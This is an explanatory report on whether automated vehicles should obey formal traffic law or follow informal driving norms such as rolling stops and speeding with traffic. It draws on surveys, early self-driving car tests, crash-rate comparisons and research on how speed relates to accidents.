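# Informal driving norms versus traffic law for automated vehicles

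## The rules of the road and how people actually drive

Automated vehicles use software to do some or all of the driving. They share the road with human drivers, whose habits often differ from written traffic law. The companies that build the software have had to decide whether it should follow the law or those habits, and regulators have had to decide what to allow.

At a four-way stop on quiet residential streets, with an open view and no other car in sight, nearly every driver slows to walking pace, looks both ways and drives on without fully stopping. Americans call this a rolling stop, and it is illegal. California's vehicle code, for instance, requires drivers to stop at the limit line, or before the crosswalk or intersection if there is no line, even when the road is empty.

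The maker of an automated car has to choose whether it comes to a full stop or a rolling one. If it stops fully, it obeys the law but behaves unlike almost everybody around it. A rolling stop lets it fit in, but means the maker has built a traffic offence into a product.

*Compliance with Legal Regulations* (Feest, 1968) describes a similar scene in Berkeley, California. Feest watched 391 cars at three stop signs, leaving out drivers who had to wait for cross traffic, since they would have stopped anyway. Only 14% came to a full stop. Another 62% rolled through very slowly, 21% slowed a little, and 4% kept their speed. Among a small group of drivers who met cross traffic, 78% stopped fully.

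Three intersections in Berkeley, a university town, cannot establish a national rate, and Feest did not think they established one even for Berkeley. The rate was different in New Zealand, where video footage showed one driver in three failing to stop, even with another vehicle approaching, according to Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018). In Zhang and Steinbach's *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2026), a survey of about 2,700 licensed US drivers, 47% thought that other local drivers always or almost always come to a complete stop at stop signs, and 18% thought they hardly ever or never do. Some of this disagreement may come from the word "stop", because, as Feest noted, a driver can experience a slow roll as a full stop.

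### Rules, practices and norms

A *formal rule* is a rule of the road written in a statute, a regulation or an official sign. A *common practice* is what most drivers in a place do, whether or not it is lawful. An *informal norm* is a common practice that other drivers expect and accept, and may punish you for ignoring, for example by honking.

A common practice is not always an informal norm, because people often do things that they think nobody ought to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others ought to do. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), four of whose seven authors work at the driverless taxi company Waymo, applies this distinction to traffic. The two kinds of expectation can differ widely, as they do for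 drunk driving. People who drive at night expect some other drivers to be drunk, and 30% of the US drivers who died in crashes in 2022 were over the usual legal limit for alcohol, yet hardly anyone thinks drunk driving is acceptable. Normative expectations are also mutual, in that I expect you to conform and believe that you expect the same of me.

Speeding is harder to classify. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues group it with drunk driving, as something people expect but do not endorse, and say the normative expectation is a safe speed "anchored by the posted limit". American drivers describe it differently. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues ran eight focus groups with 58 drivers and then surveyed more than 16,000 for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. Focus group participants distinguished "technically" speeding, which begins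 one mile per hour over the limit, from speeding that anyone would mind. Five over hardly counted, and ten over was usually the most they considered acceptable. They found drivers who kept to the limit odd and annoying, and one woman described other drivers beeping at her for doing so. Two of the eight groups consisted of people who had reported speeding a lot, so the discussions probably skew toward their views, but 49% in the national survey also agreed that going with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit.

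However, when Zhang and Steinbach asked about driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, 83% of respondents said that people important to them would disapprove. Together, the two surveys suggest that drivers consider it normal to go a little over the limit, but that 10 mph over is about the most they accept and 15 mph over needs an excuse. Most drivers also want limits to stay roughly where they are, with some leeway in how they apply. When Steinbach and colleagues asked drivers to choose limits themselves, most picked figures only slightly higher than the ones they expected to find.

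The evidence that the rolling stop is a norm is weaker. It was common practice at Feest's three crossings, but drivers with a passenger made a full stop about twice as often as drivers alone (21% against 10%). Feest took this as a sign of social pressure to follow the formal rule.

### Three kinds of departure

Drivers leave the letter of the law for different reasons, and the reasons matter when someone has to decide what a machine may copy.

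Some informal practices help drivers coordinate, as when two cars reach a four-way stop together and one driver waves the other through, or a highway driver slows to let a car in from the ramp. Formal rules often don't fully cover these situations. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lane change in congested traffic, where the law forbids a collision but doesn't specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap. Drivers rely on informal norms instead, and these vary by place. A lane change that counts as aggressive in one region may be expected, even necessary, in another. Software that knows only the traffic code has very little guidance in these situations, though there are also few rules for it to break.

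Other practices save time. Traffic law clearly covers rolling stops and speeding on an open road, and drivers break it to gain a few seconds or minutes. But a driver who does 75 in a 65 zone because everyone else is doing 75 is also coordinating. When people are asked why they speed, adapting to the surrounding traffic is among the most common answers, along with hurry, enjoyment and boredom. Much of the later argument about automated vehicles depends on how much of the speeding on real roads is coordination and how much is haste.

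Circumstances sometimes force drivers to depart from the usual rules. If a delivery truck blocks a lane beside a solid centre line, for example, drivers can get past only by crossing the line. Some traffic codes provide for such obstructions, while others leave them to drivers' good sense. Philip Brown (2018), in *My Car Broke the Law*, a post for the *Michigan Technology Law Review*, describes a car that can join a crowded highway safely only by going one mile per hour over the limit. A human driver would do so without a thought. Brown argued that if a manufacturer's software did the same and a crash followed, the manufacturer would probably be "negligent per se", meaning that a court would treat the breach of the law as carelessness in itself.

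The border between convenience and necessity is not always clear. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who is stuck behind a car waiting to turn left and crosses a solid white line to pass it on the right. This breaks a rule, and the driver could wait instead, but passing saves time and keeps the traffic behind flowing. Wang and colleagues think automated vehicles need to understand such norms, but state explicitly that they are not claiming the vehicles should violate traffic regulations.

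### Police tolerance, and how common speeding is

Law and practice can differ for decades because the police do not always enforce every rule. In Berkeley in 1966, officers issued citations for 22,158 moving violations, of which 617 (under 3%) were for stop signs. Feest had the impression that the police mostly cited a stop-sign violation when it came with another offence, particularly after an accident. The formal rule stayed in force, while the rolling stop became part of what Feest called the "living law".

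Police tolerance for speeding can be roughly expressed in numbers. Brown reports a guideline from Britain's police chiefs of "10% + 2", meaning 10 per cent of the limit plus 2 mph, so enforcement would begin at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a motorway with a limit of 70. Steinbach and colleagues surveyed American drivers, who expected enforcement to begin 10 to 12 mph over the limit, depending on the road. One 71-year-old man called ten over "almost like a common law", but drivers also knew that it was not law. When a member of one focus group asked whether "I was going with the flow of traffic" would work on an officer who had pulled you over, two others said no.

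Police discretion differs from legal permission because an officer who may let a driver go may also write the ticket, and a court can still apply the formal rule after a crash. This arrangement suits individual drivers, who do not have to justify their choices in advance, but it suits software poorly. A company has to decide beforehand how far over the limit its vehicles may go, and that decision applies to every vehicle that runs the software.

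Estimates of how many people speed depend on whether they come from surveys or measured speeds. The recent US figures come from surveys. Zhang and Steinbach found that 48% of drivers had gone 15 mph over the limit on a freeway at least once in the previous 30 days, and 37% had gone 10 mph over on a residential street. Only 13% did so on freeways regularly or fairly often. People under-report behavior they expect others to disapprove of, so the true shares may be higher. *Study Finds Speeding Is The New Limit*, Garcia's article on the survey by Steinbach and colleagues, reports that 79% of drivers speed by some amount at least occasionally. Three in ten of the same drivers agreed that "No one actually drives the speed limit", according to the motoring federation AAA (2026).

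Europe has measurements. In Great Britain in 2024, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did so on motorways, against 9% on single carriageways under the higher national limit, according to the government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. These are speeds in free-flowing traffic, where drivers can choose. For the EU, Van den Berghe and Stelling (2025), in *Trendline 2022-2025*, collected the share of cars within the limit on weekdays in daytime:

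| Type of road | Lowest share within the limit | Highest share within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 34% (Netherlands) | 94% (Italy) |
| Rural roads | 29% (Latvia) | 96% (Bulgaria) |
| Urban roads, 50 km/h limit | 23% (Poland) | 76% (Portugal) |

France and Germany supplied no speed data, and part of the range comes from differences in the limits between countries. Most of the offenders behind the Dutch figure were only a little over the limit. The limit on those motorways was 100 km/h, the average car did 106, and 85% of cars stayed below 118. Drivers in Polish towns exceeded the limit by more, averaging almost 59 km/h where the limit was 50. Compliance also changes over time. On Portuguese motorways it rose from 44% in the project's previous round to 69%, and most countries improved on all three types of road.

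An automated vehicle that copied what drivers do would have to drive differently in Porto than in Poznań, and differently again a few years later. It would also be copying behavior that many Europeans do not defend. Fewer than 15% openly accept breaking the speed limit on all types of road, according to the European Road Safety Charter, a European Commission site.

### Who is driving, and who regulates

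The kind of driving software determines whether the person in the car is responsible for what it does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is *driver assistance*, in which the software steers, brakes and accelerates but a human must supervise it the whole time. That human is still legally the driver and gets the ticket if the car speeds. Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software is driver assistance in customers' cars.

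From Level 3 upwards the software is an *automated driving system*, which drives without a supervising human within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 the system can bring the vehicle to safety on its own, so the driver's seat may be empty, as it is in Waymo's taxis. Level 5 would have no restriction on conditions.

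Lawmakers have not agreed on who the driver is when an automated system is driving. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system its operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the vehicle. Germany decided the same year that a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still the driver while the system drives, though the law allows that person to turn their attention away from the road.

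In the United States, the states write traffic law. They set speed limits, license drivers and decide the terms on which driverless vehicles may use their roads. California's motor vehicle department, for example, requires a manufacturer to certify that its automated driving system is designed to comply with the state's vehicle code, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. This exception may not cover passing the parked delivery truck, since waiting behind it is safe.

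The federal government regulates the vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, so a new car or software feature needs no federal approval before it goes on sale. NHTSA's main tool is the recall, which comes after sale. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must recall and fix it, sometimes with only a software update, as Tesla did with its rolling-stop feature in 2022. NHTSA cannot ticket anyone for speeding, and the ability to break a traffic law does not by itself make a car defective, since ordinary cruise control has always been able to hold a car above the speed limit.

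Under European type approval, a national authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the KBA in Germany, must approve a type of vehicle or a function before the manufacturer may sell it. An ordinary approval from one EU country holds in all of them, but each country writes and enforces its own traffic rules. American regulators therefore tend to encounter software that speeds after it is already on the road, while a European authority must decide beforehand whether to allow it in countries whose limits and habits differ as much as the figures above.

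This makes driving a useful test case for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much alignment work asks how a system can learn and serve an individual's preferences, usually the user's. That approach is inadequate on a public road, where acting on a passenger's wish to arrive sooner can endanger pedestrians and other drivers who never chose the vehicle. Some theorists propose aligning AI to shared norms instead, but road users share two sets of norms that conflict. Legislatures set the formal rules, which apply to everyone, including people who never drive, while nearby drivers rely on the informal norms in the moment. An engineer who wants a car to follow society's norms must still choose which set it follows where they differ, as at an empty four-way stop.

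## Test cars that obeyed the letter of the law, 2009 to 2017

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. In one test that year, a car could not get through a four-way stop because its software waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, while they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. The New York Times reported the incident in September 2015, in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*.

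Google's software was stricter than the law. A stop sign requires a driver to stop and give way to whoever has priority, but the software also made the car wait until every other driver had stopped completely.

By 2015 Google had changed the program so that the car inched forward at four-way stops to claim its turn, while its sensors checked whether the other drivers were letting it go. Human drivers often settle whose turn it is by eye contact, which a computer cannot make, so the car creeps forward instead. A car can follow this informal norm without breaking the formal rule, provided it has stopped first.

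### Why a cautious planner freezes

People who build robots that move through crowds already knew this kind of paralysis. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, explained why this happens.

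The planner runs in a loop. From everything the sensors have observed so far (z), it predicts the paths of the n people nearby (f₁ to fₙ). It then calculates an expected cost J for each path r that the robot could take:

J(r) = ∫ c(r, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df₁ … dfₙ

The cost c is the length of the path plus a penalty for any collision, and p is the probability of the people's paths given the observations. The robot starts along the path with the lowest J, and the planner repeats the calculation as new observations arrive. The problem is that p does not depend on r. The software predicts people's movements as though the robot were not there, so it never predicts that anyone will make room for the robot.

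Predictions also get vaguer the further ahead they reach, and soon the areas where each person might be cover most of the floor. Many engineers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise, but Trautman showed that even perfect ones would not be enough. Given everyone's exact future path, the planner would still have to fit its own path between those fixed tracks. Each extra person takes up more of the floor, so even the best available path gets worse as the crowd grows. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot can also leave the planner with no gap, although they would have stepped apart to let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people.

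People get through crowds by adjusting to one another, so Trautman predicted the robot's path jointly with theirs, as p(r, f₁, …, fₙ | z). The calculation multiplies together separate predictions for each person and the robot, along with a factor that shrinks whenever any two come close together. This makes futures with near-collisions improbable and favours those in which the paths bend around one another. The robot then follows its own path in the most likely future.

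Trautman compared several robot planners over 488 runs in a campus dining hall at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

Trautman rejected the simpler method of predicting that everyone will give way to whatever the robot does, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint version, new observations can override the expectation of cooperation, so the robot goes around a person who does not step aside.

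In 2014 Raj Rajkumar, who co-directed an autonomous driving lab at Carnegie Mellon University, offered members of Congress rides in the lab's self-driving Cadillac. According to the Bloomberg story *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (Insurance Journal, 2015), the car drove perfectly except when it had to join Interstate 395 and cross three lanes of traffic within 150 yards. Its sensors detected the surrounding traffic, but the software had no basis for assuming that drivers would make room, so the person monitoring the car had to take over.

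Google's software made the opposite mistake in February 2016, when a test car was waiting beside some sandbags for a gap in traffic. The software predicted that a bus coming up from behind would slow down, and the test driver thought so too. The bus driver assumed the car would stay put, and the vehicles collided. Google said "we clearly bear some responsibility", according to Infopackets' *Google Self-Driving Car at Partial Fault for Crash*.

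### Keeping to the speed limit

On highways, developers had to decide whether to exceed the speed limit when everyone else did. Rajkumar's group debated this constantly and decided to obey the limit, even though "pretty much everybody on the road is just zipping past you" and Rajkumar admitted that he does the same.

In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, lead software engineer of Google's driverless car project, told Reuters that the company had programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding vehicles were speeding, because going more slowly could be dangerous. Britain's transport department replied that speed limits "will still apply to driverless cars", according to the BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014). Dolgov's reason assumes that driving more slowly than surrounding traffic makes crashes more likely, and Google's test record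 was far too small to settle whether it does.

The statement is also hard to reconcile with 2015 press reports that Google's cars followed the letter of the law "without exception". Google may have dropped the allowance by then, or the reporters may have overgeneralised. Either way, the company had been willing to program its cars to break a formal rule at least a year before the public debate about whether anyone should do so.

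Delphi, a car parts supplier, ran the longest trial of strict compliance. In spring 2015 it sent an automated Audi from San Francisco to New York, about 3,400 miles in nine days, mostly on highways. The car drove itself 99% of the time and never exceeded the speed limit. Delphi's technology chief, Jeff Owens, said other drivers responded with "a few hateful gestures" (Associated Press, *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, 2015).

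The person in the driver's seat took over only in tricky situations, such as a construction zone with weaving traffic. In another, police had stopped on the right shoulder and the car failed to move over into a busy left lane, much as the Cadillac had failed to cross Interstate 395.

Alain Kornhauser, who directed Princeton's transportation program, concluded that lawmakers should change the rules. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*, he complained that driving laws come with a "wink". If everyone knows that drivers can do 64 in a 55 zone, he argued, the sign should read 64. He also saw no reason for an automated car to make a full stop at a stop sign, since the signs exist to give people time to look both ways and the car's sensors do that in a twentieth of a second. But a full stop also shows pedestrians that the car is going to wait.

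In the best-known episode of the period, police stopped a Google car for driving too slowly. On November 12, 2015, an officer in Mountain View, California, saw traffic backing up behind the car, which was going 24 mph in a 35 mph zone on El Camino Real. The officer pulled it over and warned the people on board about impeding traffic, but didn't write a ticket. Google's team posted afterwards that people probably aren't pulled over for that very often.

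The car was slow because Google had capped its small prototypes at 25 mph. *A need for the right speed* (2015), by the project team that later became Waymo, explained that low speeds made development easier and were generally safer, since a car at 35 mph has about twice the kinetic energy of one at 25. The car was allowed on that road, but a police sergeant said it should have pulled over to let the traffic pass. The law also prohibits impeding traffic, so in this case it required much the same thing that the drivers behind wanted.

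### Who hit whom

By late 2015 many people had concluded that strict compliance with traffic law was dangerous. A Bloomberg story reported that self-driving cars crashed at twice the rate of human drivers because they "obey the law all the time". Donald Norman, a design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told the New York Times that the cars were "too safe" and had to learn the right amount of aggression, which he said depends on the culture.

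In *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2015) counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of automated driving between 2012 and September 2015, all involving Google's cars. Eight were rear-end collisions, and in eight the automated car was stopped or moving at 5 mph or less. Schoettle and Sivak found the automated car at fault in none of them. The accounts of these crashes came largely from Google, in reports to the state or on its own website, but a driver who hits a stationary car from behind is usually at fault.

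Three of the rear-end crashes of 2015 are known in some detail:

- On July 1, traffic had backed up beyond a green light, and a Google car and the two cars ahead of it braked so as not to block the intersection. A driver hit the Google car from behind, giving three employees minor whiplash.
- On August 20, a Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk and its safety driver braked as well. A sedan hit it from behind. Google's report noted that the software alone might have braked less hard, leaving the sedan more room.
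- On November 2, a Google car stopped fully at a red light before turning right, then crept forward for a better view. The driver behind had also stopped, began rolling too, and hit it at 4 mph.

Strict compliance with traffic law explains little about these crashes. On July 1 two human drivers did exactly what the Google car did, and few people would defend driving on toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The November crash fits that explanation best, since many drivers would have rolled through the turn. But the car had already finished its full stop, and its creeping may have made the other driver think it was going.

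Schoettle and Sivak calculated 9.1 crashes per million miles for automated cars and 1.9 for ordinary ones, or about 4.1 after adjusting for unreported crashes. They warned that the margins of error overlapped, so the automated cars might have crashed less often. California also required testing companies to report every collision, however slight, while the figures for human drivers left out many minor ones. Delphi's crash-free trip adds little to the comparison, because at 4.1 crashes per million miles, human drivers would make about seventy such trips for every crash.

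Google then commissioned a comparison of crash rates from Virginia Tech's transportation institute. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, January 2016) used recordings from cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, which capture collisions that drivers never report. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) later used the same recordings to study only rear-end collisions, with data on all companies testing in California up to March 2020. The table gives crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

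| Comparison | Automated cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak: all automated-car crashes against human crashes adjusted for under-reporting | 9.1 (4.5–16.3) | 4.1 (3.5–4.7) |
| Blanco and colleagues: crashes serious enough to report to police | 3.2 (0.4–11.4) | 4.2 (2.8–9.9) |
| Blanco and colleagues: all crashes | 8.8 (2.6–22.8) | 20.2 (17.7–23.0) |
| Goodall: hits from behind, all companies against all human driving | 17.2 (14.2–20.7) | 3.6 (3.0–4.3) |
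| Goodall: hits from behind, Waymo in Mountain View against human driving in business and industrial areas | 10.4 (7.5–14.0) | 7.6 (6.1–9.4) |

On a like-for-like count, Google's cars probably crashed less often than human drivers, though with only 11 crashes the evidence is weak. Teoh and Kidd's 2017 analysis, as summarised by Goodall, found that Google's cars had 9.7 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 27.6 for human drivers, but were hit from behind 7.1 times per million miles, against 2.7 for human drivers. The human figures include too many young and old drivers, who crash more. Part of the excess in rear-end collisions comes from where the companies tested, since hits from behind are more common in towns. In the most comparable setting, Waymo's cars were hit from behind about a third more often than human drivers, and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

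A car that stops where other drivers do not expect it to can get hit more often without ever being legally at fault, so legal fault does not establish what caused these crashes. Schoettle thought the cars' quick reactions surprised the drivers behind them. In Goodall's data, however, drivers were more likely to hit the automated cars when the cars were stopped than when they were moving. Choices about where and when to stop therefore look like a more plausible cause than hard braking.

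Novelty may also have contributed to the crashes. One driver in Mountain View told the New York Times about grabbing a phone to photograph a Google car at a red light. None of these studies separated stops required by law from stops made out of extra caution, so they cannot show that obeying the law caused the crashes. Dolgov acknowledged the caution, comparing the cars to "a cautious student driver or a grandma".

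### Pittsburgh's unwritten rules

By 2017 engineers were worrying about local customs as well as speed. In Pittsburgh, where Carnegie Mellon had its lab and Uber was testing self-driving cars by September 2016, courteous drivers let one oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. This custom, known as the "Pittsburgh Left", has no basis in the traffic code, which gives priority to the driver going straight. Rajkumar told the Associated Press that there was "an endless list of these cases" in which people know when to bend or break the rules. Missy Cummings, who ran a robotics lab at Duke University, said driverless cars "don't understand social graces".

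An automated car can sometimes accommodate such a custom without breaking the law. When going straight, it can wait a moment for a driver turning left, and its software needs to allow for the custom anyway because that driver may already be turning. If the automated car made the left turn first, it would be taking priority that the law gives to the oncoming driver and relying on a stranger to know the custom.

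People can also exploit software that follows the rules. Bill Windsor, a safety expert at the insurer Nationwide, had a new Volvo whose cruise control kept a safe distance from the car ahead, and drivers in the next lane often tried to squeeze into the gap. In a few cases, motorists deliberately pulled in front of cars they knew had automatic braking, according to Consumerist's *The Real Problem With Self-Driving Cars*.

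Google had been trying to make its cars more "aggressive" since at least 2015. By this, Dolgov meant driving like law-abiding humans who fit into the traffic. IndustryWeek's *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You* reported that Waymo later used simulations to teach its cars to inch forward at flashing yellow lights. This was an early step towards the more assertive driving of its taxis in the 2020s.

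## Whether driving at the speed of traffic is safer than keeping to the limit

Google let its cars go up to 10 mph over the limit because, Dolgov said, driving slower than the surrounding traffic can be dangerous. Tesla's European software, which can raise its permitted speed to suit surrounding traffic, relies on a similar idea. About half the drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey agreed with it. The best-known scientific support for the idea is a government study of American rural highways in the 1950s, which road safety researchers have argued about ever since.

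### Solomon's curve

*Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964) gives accident rates by speed for 600 miles of highway in 11 states. State officials collected the accident reports of nearly 10,000 drivers, and concealed devices measured the speeds of 290,000 drivers on the same stretches. Solomon divided the number of drivers who had accidents at each speed by the miles that all traffic covered at that speed. At about 50 mph by day, for example, 911 drivers had accidents in 715 million miles, or 127 per 100 million miles.

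| Speed by day | Share of all miles | Drivers in accidents per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 22 mph or less | 0.1% | 43,238 |
| 23–32 mph | 1.0% | 1,147 |
| 33–37 mph | 2.3% | 550 |
| 38–42 mph | 9.0% | 223 |
| 43–47 mph | 14.2% | 177 |
| 48–52 mph | 25.7% | 127 |
| 53–57 mph | 18.5% | 136 |
| 58–62 mph | 16.7% | 95 |
| 63–72 mph | 11.1% | 84 |
| 73 mph or more | 1.4% | 139 |

The average speed was about 52 mph. Solomon plotted accident rates against each driver's difference from the local average and found a U-shaped curve, with the lowest rate at or slightly above the average. He concluded that drivers run more risk the further they depart from the average in either direction.

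Even taken at face value, the curve gives limited support for programming automated vehicles to speed. The very high accident rates were for cars travelling some 30 mph below the average speed. Drivers at around 40 mph, roughly 10 mph below the average, had accidents less than twice as often as those at 50 mph. High-speed accidents were also far deadlier. In the daytime, 22 people died for every 100 vehicles involved in accidents at 73 mph or more, compared with one to four at speeds below 63 mph.

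### Objections to the curve

Solomon had measured speeds for ordinary traffic but only estimates for the cars that crashed. The estimates came from police officers, witnesses and the drivers, who had reason to understate their speed. About a fifth of the reports gave no speed. Solomon calculated that if every driver had understated their speed by 5 mph, the curve would barely change.

Scattered mistakes in the reported speeds matter more because so few cars travel very slowly. Cars doing 22 mph or less covered 2.7 million of the study's 2.8 billion daytime miles. If the reports wrongly put just 1% of the 5,983 daytime accident drivers in that group, those errors alone would give it a rate of about 2,200 per 100 million miles, ten times the overall average. According to Davis, Davuluri and Pei's *Speed as a Risk Factor in Serious Run-off-Road Crashes*, White and a co-author showed in 1970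 that plausible errors can produce a curve like Solomon's even if risk does not depend on speed.

Another problem is that Solomon's accident data included turning cars but the measurements of ordinary traffic did not, as Shinar (1998) pointed out in *Speed and Crashes*, a review for the US Transportation Research Board. A driver who is hit from behind while braking for a farm entrance can therefore count as a slow driver, despite having done 60 mph a few seconds earlier. Solomon thought that up to half of the accidents at 10 to 30 mph might have happened at intersections, but that removing them would not change the basic finding.

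The Research Triangle Institute, in *Speed and Accidents* (1970), checked this in Monroe County, Indiana. Trained investigators studied 200 crashes on about 70 miles of state road, and sensors in one highway recorded the speed of passing traffic. In 44% of the crashes, at least one vehicle was turning or reacting to another that was. West and Dunn published these rates from the study in 1971, and Shinar reproduces them:

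| Speed compared with average traffic | Vehicles in crashes per million miles, all crashes | The same without turning crashes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15.5 mph slower | 42.3 | 6.3 |
| 5.5 to 15.5 mph slower | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Within 5.5 mph | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5.5 to 15.5 mph faster | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| More than 15.5 mph faster | 8.5 | 6.9 |

When turning crashes are excluded, cars 5.5 to 15.5 mph slower than the traffic crashed no more often than cars near the average. A car doing 65 mph among others doing 75 would fall into that group. Cars more than 15.5 mph slower or faster than the traffic still had much higher crash rates. But thirteen months in one county is too little data to show much about unusual speeds, and the institute's own report gives somewhat different figures for the extremes (9.8 for both).

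Harkey and colleagues found the U-shape again in 1990 in North Carolina and Colorado, even after leaving out crashes at intersections, though Shinar doubts the accuracy of their speed data as well. In Australia, Fildes and colleagues measured drivers' speeds on the road and asked them about their past crashes. Crashes rose steadily with speed, with no U-shape, but none of the drivers were as slow as Solomon's slowest.

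Later case-control studies improved the comparison by matching each crashed car with others that had passed the same place under similar conditions. Kloeden, McLean and colleagues (1997), in *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*, compared 151 cars from injury crashes in Adelaide, Australia, with 604 others. They reconstructed the crashed cars' speeds from evidence at the scene and measured the others with a laser gun. The risk doubled with each 5 km/h above the 60 km/h limit, and they found no sign of extra risk below it. In a 2001 paper with the same main title, Kloeden, Ponte and McLean found that driving 5 km/h faster in the city, or 10 km/h faster in the country, raised the risk about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05 g per 100 ml, which roughly doubles it.

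The most useful results for a car that keeps to the limit come from the Australian state of Victoria. Fitzharris, Corben and colleagues (2022), in *Speed, Crash Risk and Injury Severity*, studied 146 crashes that put a driver in hospital, after excluding any that involved alcohol or drugs. Their comparison drivers had passed the same spot in the same direction, making the same manoeuvre. Relative to driving at the limit, the risk of such a crash was:

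- 0.48 at 10 km/h below the limit
- 0.69 at 5 km/h below
- 1.44 at 5 km/h above
- 2.09 at 10 km/h above

Fitzharris and colleagues found that a curve fit the data no better than a steady rise in risk with speed. They measured speed against the limit, but the average driver in Victoria drives close to the limit, so a car 10 km/h below it was also about 10 km/h slower than the traffic. Drivers at that speed had about half the usual risk.

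However, the analysis covered only serious crashes in which a car left its lane or crossed another's path. It left out rear-end collisions, which are the crashes people fear for a slow car and the kind that most of Google's crashed test cars were in. The study therefore shows that slower drivers are less likely to have a severe crash of the two kinds it covered, but it does not rule out that they are rear-ended more often.

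### Overtaking and the spread of speeds

There is still a reasonable argument that unusual speeds cause trouble. In 1971 Ezra Hauer showed mathematically that a driver has the fewest encounters with other cars, by passing or being passed, when travelling at the median speed. Suppose that q cars an hour use a road in one direction, with speeds u distributed according to f(u). A car that covers a distance L at speed v will pass, or be passed by, this many others:

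N(v) = qL ∫ |1/v − 1/u| f(u) du

The term inside the bars is the difference between the times two cars take to cover a mile. Its absolute value multiplied by L is the length of the time window in which the second car must set out for one to pass the other. The average of these absolute differences is smallest for a car driving at the median speed, so N is too. If 1,000 cars an hour drive at 75 mph and one drives at 65, about 20 cars will pass the slower car every ten miles.

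The number of overtakings does not show how many end in a crash. Shinar notes that passing and changing lanes made up less than 5% of the manoeuvres of crashed vehicles in the United States, and that nearly 70% of speed-related fatal crashes involved a single vehicle. Some drivers may run off the road while avoiding another vehicle, but an in-depth study in Indiana found these "phantom" vehicles to be a probable factor in only 3.8% of crashes.

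The economist Charles Lave made the strongest statistical case for this view in 1985, using data from 48 states. He found that, on most types of road, fatality rates rose with the spread of speeds, and that average speed made no significant difference once the spread was held constant. Critics who reanalysed the question agreed that the spread mattered but found that average speed did too. Comparisons between states also confound speed with many other differences, such as road design. Elvik (2014) reviewed the research in *Speed and road safety* and concluded that a wider spread of speeds goes with more accidents, but that nobody could yet model the relationship mathematically.

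### When all the traffic goes faster

Much better evidence exists on what happens when the average speed changes. The usual formula is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson set out and tested in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004). If the mean speed on a road changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of accidents changes from Y₀ to Y₁:

Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁/V₀)ⁿ

In his power model, Nilsson set the exponent n at 2 for all injury accidents, 3 for fatal and serious accidents combined, and 4 for fatal accidents. A 10% rise in mean speed therefore multiplies injury accidents by 1.1² = 1.21 and fatal accidents by 1.1⁴ = 1.46. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) checked the model against 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that it described them well, though speed made less difference in towns than in rural areas.

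*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) examines newer studies of changes to speed limits or their enforcement in 13 countries. It finds that safer cars have not made speed less important. The best-fitting exponent for injury accidents was about 4, twice Nilsson's figure. For the number of deaths it was between 5.5 and 6.7, which is consistent with Nilsson's model. The model puts that exponent between 4 and 8 because higher speeds increase both the number of fatal accidents and the number of people killed in each.

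An exponential version fitted the data about equally well:

Y₁ = Y₀ × e^(β(V₁ − V₀))

Here speeds are in km/h, and β is about 0.06 for injury accidents and 0.08 for deaths. In the exponential model the effect depends on the change in km/h, rather than on the percentage change as in the power model. A 10% rise in speed therefore multiplies deaths by about 1.5 when the starting speed is 50 km/h and by about 1.9 when it is 80 km/h. These estimates are less reliable on the fastest roads. Taken literally, the data implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues considered this implausible, so they also fitted both models without the highest speeds.

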